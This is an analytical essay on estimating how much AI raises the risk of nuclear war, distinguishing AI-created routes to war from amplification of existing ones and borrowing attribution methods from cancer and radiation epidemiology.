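The same problem affects a published guess about the total effect of AI. In Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023), Oliver Guest groups the dangers by what AI does. He thought they made nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30% more likely, assuming that no transformative AI arrived. He attributed roughly 45% of the increase to AI weakening second-strike forces, 30% to AI taking over launch decisions, 20% to AI degrading the information leaders receive, and 5% to AI controlling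 conventional weapons whose actions escalate. Guest stresses that these are subjective views without a formal model behind them.

The estimate of "about 30% more likely" applies only to the level of background risk that Guest had in mind, so it is not a general multiplier of 1.3. About nine of the 30 points come from delegated launch, and a machine that could misfire in calm times would not become safer if ordinary crises became rarer.

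### A push towards the threshold

Some effects of AI only make leaders more willing to launch, without adding a step to any route to nuclear war. In Baum and colleagues' model, nuclear war begins when a state's inclination to use nuclear weapons crosses its threshold. The inclination is how strongly the state, or the person with the power to launch, wants to use them at a given time, and the threshold is how strong that wish must be before the state acts.

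Tension and false alarms raise the inclination to use nuclear weapons. A strong norm against nuclear weapons raises the threshold for acting on that inclination, while low-yield weapons may lower it. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces dropped practice depth charges to force up a Soviet submarine, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain, Valentin Savitsky, was ready to fire, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. If so, only Savitsky had crossed his threshold. The submarine's communications officer later said that the crew never came close to launching on purpose. Because these accounts conflict, it is hard to tell even in hindsight how inclined the officers were to fire.

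Because both quantities are uncertain, Baum and colleagues draw each as a probability distribution, without numbers. To add some, suppose that the threshold is fixed and that a leader's inclination varies from one confrontation to the next along a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let z be the distance from the average inclination to the threshold, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The chance of crossing the threshold is the area of the curve beyond z:

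P = 1 − Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. Suppose AI-generated propaganda makes leaders slightly more inclined to launch and shortens the distance by 0.1 standard deviations.

| Distance to threshold, z | Chance of crossing | After a shift of 0.1 | Factor | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.0048% | 1.52 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.187% | 1.38 | 0.05 |
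| 2 | 2.28% | 2.87% | 1.26 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 18.4% | 1.16 | 2.5 |

The same push raises a small risk by a larger factor than a large risk, but adds more probability to the large one, so its effect is not a constant factor or a constant addition. Far from the threshold, a shift of d multiplies the risk by roughly exp(d × z), where z is the distance to the threshold.

This result depends on the shape of the curve. If the chance of crossing the threshold fell by the same proportion with each step away from it, as in an exponential distribution, the push would multiply every risk by the same factor. If the inclination were equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed range that included the threshold, the push would add the same amount of risk wherever the threshold lay, as long as the shift didn't carry the whole range past it. The same propaganda could therefore multiply the risk, add to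 it or do something in between, and nobody has measured the actual distribution.

Under the bell curve, the push is better classed as an amplifier by these tests. Leaders could cross the threshold without AI, and the increase in risk approaches zero as the background risk does. Doubling the background risk from 0.135% to 0.27% raises the increase from 0.052 to 0.096 percentage points, which is slightly less than double. The amplifying factor therefore shrinks as confrontations become more dangerous. An analyst who measured a factor of 1.38 in mild confrontations and applied it to severe ones, with a background risk of 2.28%, would predict a total risk of 3.1% instead of the correct 2.9%.

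That error is small, and much smaller than the uncertainty about the background hazard, but it grows with the size of the push. A push of one standard deviation would multiply a risk of 0.135% by 17 and a risk of 2.28% by only 7.

### War over a lead in AI

AI could also give a state a new reason to start a war that then follows a familiar course. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, considers a period when AI automates scientific research, so that all technology, including weapons, advances much faster than it does now. In this scenario, one state pulls ahead and will soon be able to overpower every other. A rival that expects this may decide to go to war before it happens.

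Both states would be better off with a deal in which the leading state promised not to abuse its power. The obstacle is what the political scientist James Fearon calls a commitment problem. States keep many promises today because others can punish them for breaking their word. A state with an overwhelming lead would have no punishment to fear, so its rival would have little reason to trust its promise.

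Secrecy makes this worse, because when technology changes faster, each side has more information that the other lacks. A state might attack to prevent a lead that its rival was never going to gain. Even where a peaceful settlement exists, leaders might not find it in time. Cotton-Barratt thinks that AI could eventually help, for example by inspecting weapons without revealing other secrets or by enforcing treaties, but he expects the danger to rise before governments have these tools and trust them.

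He also suggests that a naive observer might think a takeoff equally likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold or to raise it tenfold. With a background risk of 1% per year, the result would be either 0.1% or 10%, which average about 5%, so the two possibilities do not cancel out.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), however, found that the probability of such a war is low in absolute terms. Their paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studies three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks. They also thought a leading state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than a trailing state would be to prevent a rival's.

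*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that a state would risk nuclear war to stop a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to stop the programme, and the rival's activity looks harmless. But the paper adds that the United States did risk nuclear war in 1962, and that a state might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Brundage worries that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War powers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction.

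American analysts have begun to discuss such attacks openly. In September 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, published a report on what the United States could do if China were about to reach AGI first. In passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the report's lead author, Jacob Stokes, proposes sabotage and cyberattacks first and describes missiles and bombs as the "final option" and the most dangerous, although the article's headline makes bombing sound like a recommendation. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times replied with *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, which called the idea a fantasy and pointed out that both countries are nuclear powers.

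A preventive war over a rival's lead in AI could reasonably be called a new route to nuclear war. Without AI, there would be no takeoff and no lead to fear. The danger would also exist between two states with no other dispute, because they could still fear being overpowered. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) likewise treats preventive war as separate from the ways AI could weaken nuclear deterrence.

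The case for calling it an amplifier is that states have long fought preventive wars against rivals they expected to grow stronger, and AI would be one more cause of a shift in power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by the same two authors and Matthew Rendall, describes the danger of war as a new version of an old concern. The events that would follow a decision to attack are also not new. A strike on a data centre would lead to a crisis or a conventional war, which could then escalate in any of the ways that Baum and colleagues list.

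Each side is partly right, as separating the motive for an attack from its consequences shows. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of one nuclear power attacking another's AI programme is 1% per year, and that one such attack in ten ends in nuclear war. These attacks would then contribute 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1% per year, to the chance of nuclear war. This contribution is additive in that it doesn't depend on the number of older disputes, since the fear of a rival's lead can arise without them. It is also multiplicative, because it scales with the chance that fighting between nuclear powers turns nuclear. If better communication halved that chance for every kind of conflict, the contribution would fall to 0.05% per year.

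A false alarm that occurs only during crises has the opposite structure, because AI introduces the alarm into crises of a kind that existed before it. In both cases one factor could not exist without AI, so both count as new routes, even though the amount of risk they add depends on conditions that AI did not create.

An arms race that makes ordinary crises more frequent still amplifies an existing risk, because those crises arise from disputes that states already have. A war over Taiwan could involve both effects. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its status was in dispute long before AI. If an AI race made a familiar crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, it would amplify an old danger. If a state attacked only to cut off a rival's supply of chips before an AI takeoff, the war would have come by a new route. A government would probably be motivated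 by both the old dispute and the chip supply, and its own leaders might not be able to say which was decisive.

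## How much of the risk to attribute to AI

An analyst can ask how much of the total risk comes from AI even if nobody can establish why a particular war began. The usual measure is the attributable fraction, which is the excess hazard divided by the total hazard. This is the share of the hazard that would disappear without the AI effects if everything else stayed the same.

### One effect at a time

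Suppose AI only adds a new route to war. The total hazard is h₀ + a and the excess is a, so

attributable fraction = a / (h₀ + a)

In the running example, the background hazard is 1.0% per year and AI adds 0.2%, so AI accounts for 0.2/1.2, or 17%, of the total. This share falls as the background hazard rises, and would be 6% with a background of 3%.

Now suppose AI only amplifies the old routes. The total is m·h₀, the excess is (m − 1)h₀, and the background cancels:

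attributable fraction = (m − 1)h₀ / (m·h₀) = 1 − 1/m

With a multiplier m of 1.3, 23% of the risk is attributable to AI, whatever the size of the background hazard. The share is 23% rather than 30% because the extra 0.3 is divided by the new total, 1.3. If AI makes the old routes safer, m is below 1 and the share is negative, so it is clearer to state the share of the background hazard that AI prevents, which is 1 − m.

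When both effects are present, the total probability of nuclear war is 1.5% per year. AI accounts for 0.5 percentage points of this, so the attributable fraction is a third. Amplification contributes 0.3 points (20% of the total), and the new route contributes 0.2 points (13%).

The two fractions for the effects alone, 17% and 23%, add up to 40%. This is too high because the first is a share of 1.2 and the second a share of 1.3, while the true total is 1.5. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example of the same error, in which two exposures cause cancer and nobody has both. The separate fractions are 17% and 38%, which add up to 54% before rounding, but the two exposures together account for only about 44% of the cancers. An analyst can avoid the error by dividing every contribution by the same total.

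AI's share of the risk also depends on whether the analyst divides hazards or probabilities. In the running example, AI raises the probability of war over a century from 63% to 78%, so it accounts for 19% of the probability but 33% of the hazard. Over three centuries, its share of the probability falls to 4%, because war would be nearly certain with or without AI. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, prefer rates for this reason. Smokers and non-smokers all die eventually, so comparing their risks of death over a long enough period would attribute no deaths to smoking.

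### What the fraction says about a single war

If a nuclear war came about by a new route that AI had created, investigators could in principle trace it to AI. They would look for an inference that no older system or human analyst would have made, and for the orders that followed from it. The war might destroy the records, but there would still be an answer to whether AI caused it.

A war is harder to attribute to AI when AI amplified an existing route to it. Suppose leaders in a crisis had five minutes to check a false alarm, instead of the fifteen they would once have had, and launched. They could have made the same mistake without AI, and nothing about the war would show whether the extra ten minutes would have prevented it. An analyst can only say that some share of such wars is excess. In the running example, that share is 0.3/1.3, or 23%.

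The figure depends on what we know about the route to war. In the earlier illustration, AI raised the annual hazard from crises from 0.6% to 0.9% and left the hazard from familiar false alarms in calm periods at 0.4%. A third of the wars that grow out of crises are therefore excess, but none of the wars that start with a familiar false alarm in a calm period are.

It is a common fallacy, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, to conclude that a war on an old route has a 23% chance of having been caused by AI. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) explains the error with the example of military personnel exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, but only 18 would have without the radiation. The excess is six cases, a quarter of the total.

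The radiation may have caused six new cases and had no effect on the other 18, in which case it caused a quarter of the total. Or it may have made everyone's leukaemia appear five years early. Six cases that would have appeared after the 20 years would then fall within them, so the count would still be 24, but the radiation would have harmed all 24 people. Even a perfect comparison group could not show which happened, because the counts would be the same either way.

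A multiplier of 1.3 can be read in the same two ways. AI might occasionally cause a war before the one that would have happened anyway, without changing when that later war would have come. In that case, it causes 23% of wars on the old routes. Or AI might speed up every step by which relations between nuclear powers break down, so that a war due in 100 years comes in 77. If the hazard of war is constant over time, as is usually assumed, shortening every wait by that proportion also multiplies the hazard by 1.3, but AI would have hastened every war. Greenland and Robins give a more extreme example, in which an exposure halves everyone's remaining life. The death rate doubles, so the attributable fraction is 50%, even though the exposure contributed to every death.

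The hazards do set a minimum for the share of histories in which AI hastens the war. With a background risk of 1% per year and a multiplier of 1.3, the chance of war by year 87 is 58% without AI and 68% with it. This gap of about 10 points is the widest at any date, and it can only come from histories in which AI moved the war from after year 87 to before it. AI must therefore hasten the war in at least 10% of histories. The true share could be anywhere between 10% and 100%, and 23% is correct only under a particular account of how AI acts.

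Narrowing that range requires a model of how AI could lead to a launch. In the earlier formula for false alarms, officers need five minutes on average to resolve an alarm, and an alarm still unresolved after five minutes has an 86% chance of being resolved in the next ten. If AI had cut the time available from fifteen minutes to five, and leaders launched because that time ran out, an investigator who trusted the formula could say that the launch probably wouldn't have happened without AI. That conclusion would depend on the details of the case, which the overall multiplier leaves out.

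Greenland and Robins think no single measure suits every purpose, and they suggest measuring the time lost directly where timing matters. At a constant hazard of 1.0% per year, the average wait for a nuclear war is 100 years. If AI raises the hazard to 1.5%, the average wait falls to 67 years, a loss of one third. This equals the attributable fraction because the hazard is constant. Measuring the time lost doesn't require any claim about which wars AI caused.

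### When both effects act on the same war

So far the amplifiers have acted only on the old routes. But if AI shortens decision time, officers also have less time to catch a mistake that only learned software could make. Suppose the multiplier applies in full to the new route. The total becomes

h = m × (h₀ + a) = 1.3 × 1.2% = 1.56% per year

The excess over the background is 0.56 points, in three parts:

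excess = (m − 1)h₀ + a + (m − 1)a = 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.06

The amplifiers alone would add 0.30 points, and the new route alone would add 0.20. The remaining 0.06 is the joint excess, which appears only when both are present.

| What is removed | Hazard left, % per year | Reduction, points |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifiers only | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| New route only | 1.30 | 0.26 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The separate reductions add up to 0.62 points, more than the whole excess, because both include the joint 0.06. Each correctly describes what would happen if only one effect were removed, but they should not be added. If one government department restored the lost decision time and another scrapped the faulty software, whichever acted first would also remove the joint excess, and the other would achieve less than it had promised.

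Public health has the same problem on a larger scale. Lee and Wu cite estimates that attribute 39.1% of deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. These add up to 115.8%, before counting any other cause. Lee and Wu propose giving interactions between causes their own shares, so that the total is 100%. This method attributes 64% of the 1.56% hazard to background risk, 19% to amplification alone, 13% to the new route alone and 4% to the interaction between the two.

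Removing a cause with a small separate share can still prevent much of the harm, because it also removes the share that the cause produces jointly with others. For deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan, Lee and Wu attribute 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone, 19.7% to smoking alone and 27.1% to the two together. Ending betel chewing would therefore prevent 45.6% of the deaths (18.5% + 27.1%).

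Arithmetic cannot settle who is responsible for the joint share, because those cases would not have occurred if either cause had been absent. Greenland and Robins treat the division of compensation between two responsible parties as a legal question. They note that lung cancer victims who had both smoked and worked with asbestos usually received full compensation from whoever was responsible for the asbestos. An analyst could split the joint 0.06 points evenly between the software and the lost decision time, but that split would only be a convention.

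Anyone who estimates the added hazard also has to state which conditions the estimate assumes. In the invented example of the warning system, one new false alarm in 25 got past the checks. If that figure already describes officers who have less time to decide because of AI, the added hazard of 0.2% includes the amplifiers' effect, and multiplying it by 1.3 would count that effect twice. The total would be 1.5% after all. But the new route would have contributed only 0.15% with the old decision times, and the remaining 0.05 percentage points would be joint excess.

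### Why the scale matters

Whether two effects interact depends on the scale an analyst uses. They interact on the additive scale if their combined increase in risk differs from the sum of their separate increases, and on the multiplicative scale if the factor by which they together multiply the risk differs from the product of their separate factors. VanderWeele and Knol's *A Tutorial on Interaction* illustrates the difference with the risk of lung cancer.

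| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.0011 | 0.0067 |
| Smokers | 0.0095 | 0.0450 |

Asbestos alone raises the risk by 0.0056 and smoking alone raises it by 0.0084. Together they raise it by 0.0439, which is 0.0299 more than the sum, so the interaction is strongly positive on the additive scale. Asbestos alone multiplies the risk by about 6.1 and smoking alone by about 8.6. If these effects multiplied, both exposures together would multiply the risk by about 53, but they multiply it by only 41. The ratio of the observed figure to the expected one is 0.78, so the interaction is negative on the multiplicative scale.

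VanderWeele and Knol consider the additive scale more relevant than the multiplicative scale for decisions about prevention. Removing asbestos would prevent about 36 cancers per thousand exposed smokers and 6 per thousand exposed non-smokers. Ranking the two groups by risk ratio would instead put non-smokers first, since asbestos multiplies their risk by 6.1 and smokers' risk by only 4.7.

If two causes both affect the risk, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. The proof is short. Let r be the risk with neither cause, and let the causes separately raise it to r + x and r + y. With no additive interaction, the risk with both is r + x + y. With no multiplicative interaction, it is

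(r + x)(r + y) / r = r + x + y + xy/r

The two can be equal only if x or y is zero, which would mean that one of the causes does nothing.

In the running example, r is 1.0, x is 0.3 and y is 0.2, so the joint excess, xy/r, is 0.06. If the total risk is 1.5%, the two dangers don't interact on the additive scale but interact negatively on the multiplicative scale. If the total is 1.56%, they interact positively on the additive scale but don't interact on the multiplicative scale. Someone who claims that two AI dangers "interact" without naming the scale is therefore claiming little more than that both are real.

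We also can't infer much about the mechanism from an interaction. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that develops in two independent stages, each with a 1% chance. One exposure raises the chance of the first stage to 2%, and another raises the chance of the second to 5%. Neither exposure affects the stage that the other acts on. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% with the first, 0.05% with the second and 0.10% with both. Together, the exposures raise the risk by 0.09 percentage points, although their separate increases add up to only 0.05.

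Nuclear crises have the same structure. If an arms race made crises twice as frequent and shorter decision times doubled the chance that each one ended in war, the risk from crises would be four times as high. Each effect alone would add an amount equal to the original risk, and the remaining third of the increase would be joint excess, even if the arms race had no influence on decision times. A total that fits simple addition is also ambiguous, because it might come from two separate routes or from two effects on the same route that partly counteract each other. So even an analyst who knew the hazard with each effect alone, with both and with neither would have to examine the chain of events to tell whether AI had opened a new route.

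### Guest's estimate

Published figures for AI's share of the risk are rare. Oliver Guest's post for Rethink Priorities has the most detailed ones. He guessed that AI makes nuclear war over 30 years about 30% more likely. The total risk would then be 1.3 times the risk without AI, and AI's share of it would be 0.3/1.3, or about 23%.

The table divides that share among Guest's four pathways. The last column applies the distinction between new routes and amplifiers, which he does not use.

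| Pathway | Share of the excess | Share of the total risk | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker second-strike forces | 45% | 10.4% | Multiplies |
| Delegated launch decisions | 30% | 6.9% | Adds |
| Worse information for leaders | 20% | 4.6% | Multiplies |
| Autonomous conventional weapons | 5% | 1.2% | Some of each |

According to Guest, AI weakens second-strike forces by making it easier to disable nuclear weapons through cyberattacks or to find them with drones and image recognition. Both add to nuclear powers' existing fear of losing the ability to retaliate. He also describes how AI could worsen the information leaders receive, including through AI-generated fakes and attacks on early-warning systems. Hackers might make a system show a missile attack, and leaders who knew this was possible might also stop trusting a system that showed none. People could do all of this without AI,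 though less easily, so AI amplifies existing risks here.

Delegating launch decisions to AI mostly adds a new route to nuclear war. Guest also mentions a variant in which people keep the decision but defer too readily to automated advice, which would also make familiar false alarms more dangerous. Autonomous conventional weapons are the hardest to classify, because a malfunction that killed many civilians could set off an ordinary crisis, while a rapid exchange between machines connected to nuclear systems would be a new route.

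On this reading, about 65% of Guest's excess risk comes from AI multiplying existing risks, 30% comes from AI adding new ones, and 5% is unclear. If the background risk is 1.0% per year, the risk from old routes would rise to about 1.2%, and new routes would add roughly 0.1%. Guest's 30% excess therefore corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.2 plus an added hazard.

His figure also compares probabilities over 30 years, not hazards. At 1% per year, the background probability over 30 years is 26%. Increasing that by 30% gives 34%, which corresponds to a hazard of 1.37% per year, so AI would account for 27% of the hazard. If the background hazard were only 0.1% per year, the two measures would be almost equal.

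Guest's shares add up to 100%, so they already include any joint excess. This probably matters little for increases of the size he has in mind. Weaker second-strike forces would raise the risk by 13.5% and worse information by 6%. If the two multiplied across the whole background, the joint excess would be 13.5% of 6%, or 0.8 points out of a total excess of about 30. By contrast, the joint excess in the asbestos example is 68% of the total, because each exposure alone multiplies the risk at least sixfold.

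The post gives reasons to doubt its two largest shares. Guest tentatively thinks that AI is unlikely to undermine nuclear deterrence by finding or disabling weapons. He notes that the United States could supposedly follow Soviet submarines from their bases for much of the Cold War, and no nuclear war resulted. The 45% share makes sense only if false beliefs about vulnerability cause most of the harm, a danger he stresses. He also points out that a state could get much of the deterrent value of delegation by bluffing, since its rivals would struggle to check whether a machine was in charge, and he reports that officials at SIPRI's workshops seemed to think it would be crazy to build such a system.

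A reader who finds those objections convincing could cut the contribution of delegated launch from 9 points to 3. The excess would then fall from 30 points to 24, and the attributable fraction would fall only slightly, from 23% to 19%. But the share of the excess that comes from amplifying existing risks would rise from 65% to 81%.

The estimate is also one-sided by design, because all four pathways are ways AI could do harm. If AI also lowered the risk by a tenth of its background level, for instance by catching false alarms, the net increase would be 20% and the net attributable fraction 17%. The estimate is also old, since Guest did most of the reading for it in early 2022, wrote down the ideas that August and made quick edits in May 2023, three years before American forces used AI to sort targets in the war against Iran.

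### Newer forecasts

The largest survey of nuclear experts since then is relevant to Guest's biggest pathway. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people by 2045, and how their answers would change if certain events occurred by 2030. News that missile submarines had become more detectable would not have changed the median forecast.

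This is evidence against attributing nearly half of the excess to second-strike forces, but it is not conclusive. The question was about submarines, not mobile launchers, which are easier to find, and a median can stay the same even when a large minority of answers change. The survey also covered only very destructive wars.

Williams and colleagues warn that such answers do not measure causal effects. A forecaster who would be less worried after an arms control agreement might see the agreement only as a sign that relations had improved. Their Taiwan figures show how this affects attribution. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion by 2030 a 25% chance and would roughly double the forecast of catastrophe if it happened. Call the overall forecast R. The quarter of futures with an invasion then contributes 0.25 × 2R, or half the risk. The other half is spread over the remaining three quarters,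 where the risk is about 0.67R. Preventing the invasion would remove about a third of the risk if the invasion itself explained the whole difference, and less if it were partly a sign that relations had already collapsed.

Forecasters could treat AI in the same way if they had estimates of the chance that it enters a particular role and of the risk of war with and without it there. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, from the security think tank IST and the forecasting platform Metaculus, addresses the chance that AI enters a role. One of its questions is whether the United States or China will have put an artificial neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028. A forecast on that question estimates the chance of exposure, but calculating an attributable fraction also requires an estimate of how much the exposure changes the risk of war.

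In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert attributed about 67% of the risk of a global catastrophe of any kind this century to AI if the technology advances rapidly, and about 30% if it advances slowly. The survey defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Neither percentage can replace Guest's 23%, because that definition could cover engineered diseases or AI systems outside human control, and a nuclear war might not kill enough people to meet it.

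The forecasters' reasons are more useful here than their percentages. Those who attributed a high share of the risk to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave it a low share considered the older dangers substantial risks in their own right. The institute calculated each percentage by dividing a person's forecast for AI-related catastrophes by their forecast for all catastrophes, so the result depends on which events that person counts as related to AI.

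The running example shows that forecasters who agree on the facts can still attribute very different shares of the risk to AI. Suppose again that the amplifiers act only on crises. A forecaster who counted only wars by new routes would attribute 0.2 of the 1.5 points to AI, or 13%. One who counted every war that AI had made more likely would add the 0.9 points from wars that grew out of crises, bringing the share to 73%. Removing the AI effects would reduce the hazard by 33%.

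## What happens to the estimate when the background risk changes

That 33% holds only while the background hazard is 1.0% per year. People often apply an estimate to a period other than the one it was made for. Guest's figure dates from 2022, for example, so anyone who uses it today has to decide how to allow for any change in the background hazard since then.

Suppose the background risk in the running example rises to 3.0% per year because every old route becomes three times as dangerous. The amplifiers now contribute 0.3 × 3.0%, or 0.9 percentage points, and the new routes still contribute 0.2, so the true excess is 1.1 points. An analyst who had kept only the original total of 0.5 points would have to guess how to adjust it. Keeping the amount fixed would give 0.5 points, while keeping it at half the background would give 1.5.

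| Background, % per year | True excess, points | Fixed amount | Fixed proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the background risk changes from h₀ to h₁, adding a fixed amount gives an error of (m − 1)(h₁ − h₀), because it leaves out the change in the risk that amplifiers add. Using a fixed proportion gives an error of a(h₁/h₀ − 1), because it scales the risk from the new route, which has not changed. Both errors are zero at h₀, so even a perfect measurement there could not show which rule to use.

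The errors are largest in the most dangerous periods. Hellman estimated that the hazard in the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis was about eighty times the average. If the average is 1.0% per year, a multiplier of 1.3 on existing risks would add 24 percentage points to the annual rate during such a month, and the new routes would add 0.2. An estimate that treats AI's effect as a fixed amount would leave out nearly all of this increase, while one that treats it as a fixed proportion of the background risk would put the increase at 40 points.

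### Carrying cancer risks from Japan to the United States

Radiation scientists have the same problem because much of what they know about radiation and cancer comes from studying the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they need to apply it to people with different background cancer rates. *Risk Assessment Models and Methods*, from the National Academies, explains that an estimate tied to the population under study is of limited use elsewhere, so modellers look for a measure of excess risk that stays the same across populations.

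The two candidates are absolute transfer, which assumes that a given dose causes the same number of extra cancers per person everywhere, and relative transfer, which assumes that it raises the local rate by the same percentage everywhere. The choice matters greatly for stomach cancer, which is much more common in Japan than in the United States. For 100,000 American men who each receive a dose of 0.1 gray, the National Research Council's *Estimating Cancer Risk* (2006) gives 25 extra stomach cancers under relative transfer and 280 under absolute transfer.

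That calculation is in a chapter of the National Research Council's *Health Risks from Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (2006), usually called BEIR VII. Its committee chose different weights for different cancers.

| Cancer | Weight on relative transfer | Weight on absolute transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Most sites, including stomach and liver | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Lung | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Breast | 0 | 1 |
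| Thyroid | 1 | 0 |

The committee averaged the two estimates on a logarithmic scale, raising each to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. For stomach cancer, this gives 25^0.7 × 280^0.3, or about 52. The committee then divided by 1.5 to get 34, because it judged that low doses do less harm per unit than the survivors' data suggest. Its range of plausible values ran from 3 to 350.

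The main reason for favouring relative transfer is a theory of how cancers grow. An initiator, such as a chemical that causes mutations, creates abnormal cells. A promoter, such as chronic inflammation, makes those cells multiply. In a simplified form of the committee's model,

cancer rate ≈ (u + r) × g

where u is the rate at which other causes initiate abnormal cells, r is the rate at which radiation does, and g is the growth that promoters allow. The excess due to radiation is r × g. If one country has more stomach cancer because its people have more inflammation, g is higher there and the radiation excess rises in proportion. If it has more because its people meet more initiators, u is higher and the excess stays the same. The right transfer therefore depends on why the background rates differ. Most known risk factors for stomach and liver cancer seem to be promoters, which supports relative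 transfer.

Breast cancer shows why it is risky to rely too heavily on such a theory. The hormonal factors that separate Japanese from American women probably act as promoters, so the theory again favours relative transfer. But when researchers followed American women exposed to medical radiation, they found an absolute increase per unit dose similar to that in Japanese women, while the percentage increase was about three times as large in the Japanese women. The committee used the absolute model, though it noted that differences in the type and timing of exposure might have distorted the comparison. It also had thyroid cancer studies from several countries, so it did not have to rely on Japanese data alone for either cancer.

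For lung cancer, the committee relied on a study of the survivors in which the effects of smoking and radiation appeared to be additive. Smoking explains much of the difference in lung cancer between the two countries, so an additive effect favoured absolute transfer. *Evidence-based lifestyle guidance can complement radiological protection* (Wojcik, Meher and Wakeford, 2026) reports that newer analyses of the same survivors do not support that finding. Smoking and radiation reinforce each other, but by less than if their effects fully multiplied.

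The committee admitted that its weights "clearly" involved subjective judgment, and other committees have judged differently. According to Wojcik and colleagues, an earlier committee, BEIR III, used absolute transfer and BEIR V used relative transfer for every cancer. The International Commission on Radiological Protection weights the two equally for most sites, and Wojcik and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference. Equal weights on the BEIR VII scale would raise the stomach estimate from 34 to 56.

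Adding cancers together can hide this problem. The choice of transfer method accounts for 86% of the variance that the National Research Council calculated for stomach cancer in men, but only 8% for all solid cancers combined. Japan has more stomach and liver cancer and the United States has more colon, lung and prostate cancer, so the overall rates are similar and both methods give similar totals. The committee warned that the combined figure may therefore understate the uncertainty.

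The data were clearer on how to project a risk forward in time. Cancer becomes more common with age, and the survivors' records rule out an excess risk that stays constant as they grow older. The excess is not strictly proportional to the background risk either, because the percentage increase tends to shrink with age, so the committee let that percentage decline. Radiation scientists could check this against fifty years of records, but there is no record of nuclear wars that would show how AI's effect changes with the background risk.

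### Why the background rose

The cancer formula also applies to false alarms. Here u is the rate of ordinary false alarms, r is the rate of those that only AI software would raise, and g is the chance that an alarm leads to a launch. AI then adds r × g to the rate of launches. That amount stays the same if radars get worse (a higher u), but it grows if leaders become quicker to believe warnings (a higher g).

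The true excess was 1.1 points on the assumption that every old route tripled. In the earlier illustration, crises contributed 0.6% and false alarms in calm periods contributed 0.4%, and AI raised only the risk from crises, by half. The same rise in background risk can therefore produce very different results, depending on which routes rise.

| Why the background rises to 3.0% | Crises | Calm false alarms | Excess due to AI, points |
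|---|---|---|---|
| Only calm false alarms increase | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.5 |
| Every old route triples | 1.8% | 1.2% | 1.1 |
| Only crises increase | 2.6% | 0.4% | 1.5 |

These excesses include a fixed 0.2 points from new routes. If that contribution came entirely from an AI alarm that leaders believe only in a crisis, it would grow as crises became more frequent. Raising the crisis part from 0.6% to 2.6% would take 4.3 times as many crises, so the alarm would contribute 0.87 points and the total excess would be about 2.2. The excess can therefore fall outside the range between 0.5 points, which assumes a fixed amount, and 1.5 points, which assumes a fixed proportion.

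Averaging the two rules, as BEIR VII does, can come close to the true figure here, but only by luck. If every route triples, the logarithmic average of 0.5 and 1.5, with a weight of 0.7 on the proportional rule, is 1.08, very close to the true 1.1. If the background falls to 0.3%, the same weights give 0.22, while the true figure is 0.29.

An ordinary average is exact in both cases if the weights are the shares of the original excess, 60% from amplifiers and 40% from new routes, which gives 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1. But the BEIR VII weights mostly reflect how confident the committee was in each model, and being 70% confident that an effect is proportional doesn't mean that 70% of the harm is proportional. An analyst who knows the separate parts of the excess can carry each part over by its own rule, without averaging.

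### Letting the mechanism choose the measure

Medical researchers have argued about this for decades, because they test a drug on one group of patients and prescribe it to others. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2016), in *The Choice of Effect Measure for Binary Outcomes*, argue that researchers should use what they know about how the drug works to choose which measure to carry over. In their example, a treatment raises the risk of a side effect from 2% to 3% in a trial, and they want to predict its effect in a population where 10% of people would have the same complaint without the treatment.

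| What stays constant | Predicted risk with treatment |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio, 3/2 | 15% |
| Odds ratio | 14.4% |
| Difference, 1 point | 11% |
| Chance of escaping the harm, 97/98 | 10.9% |

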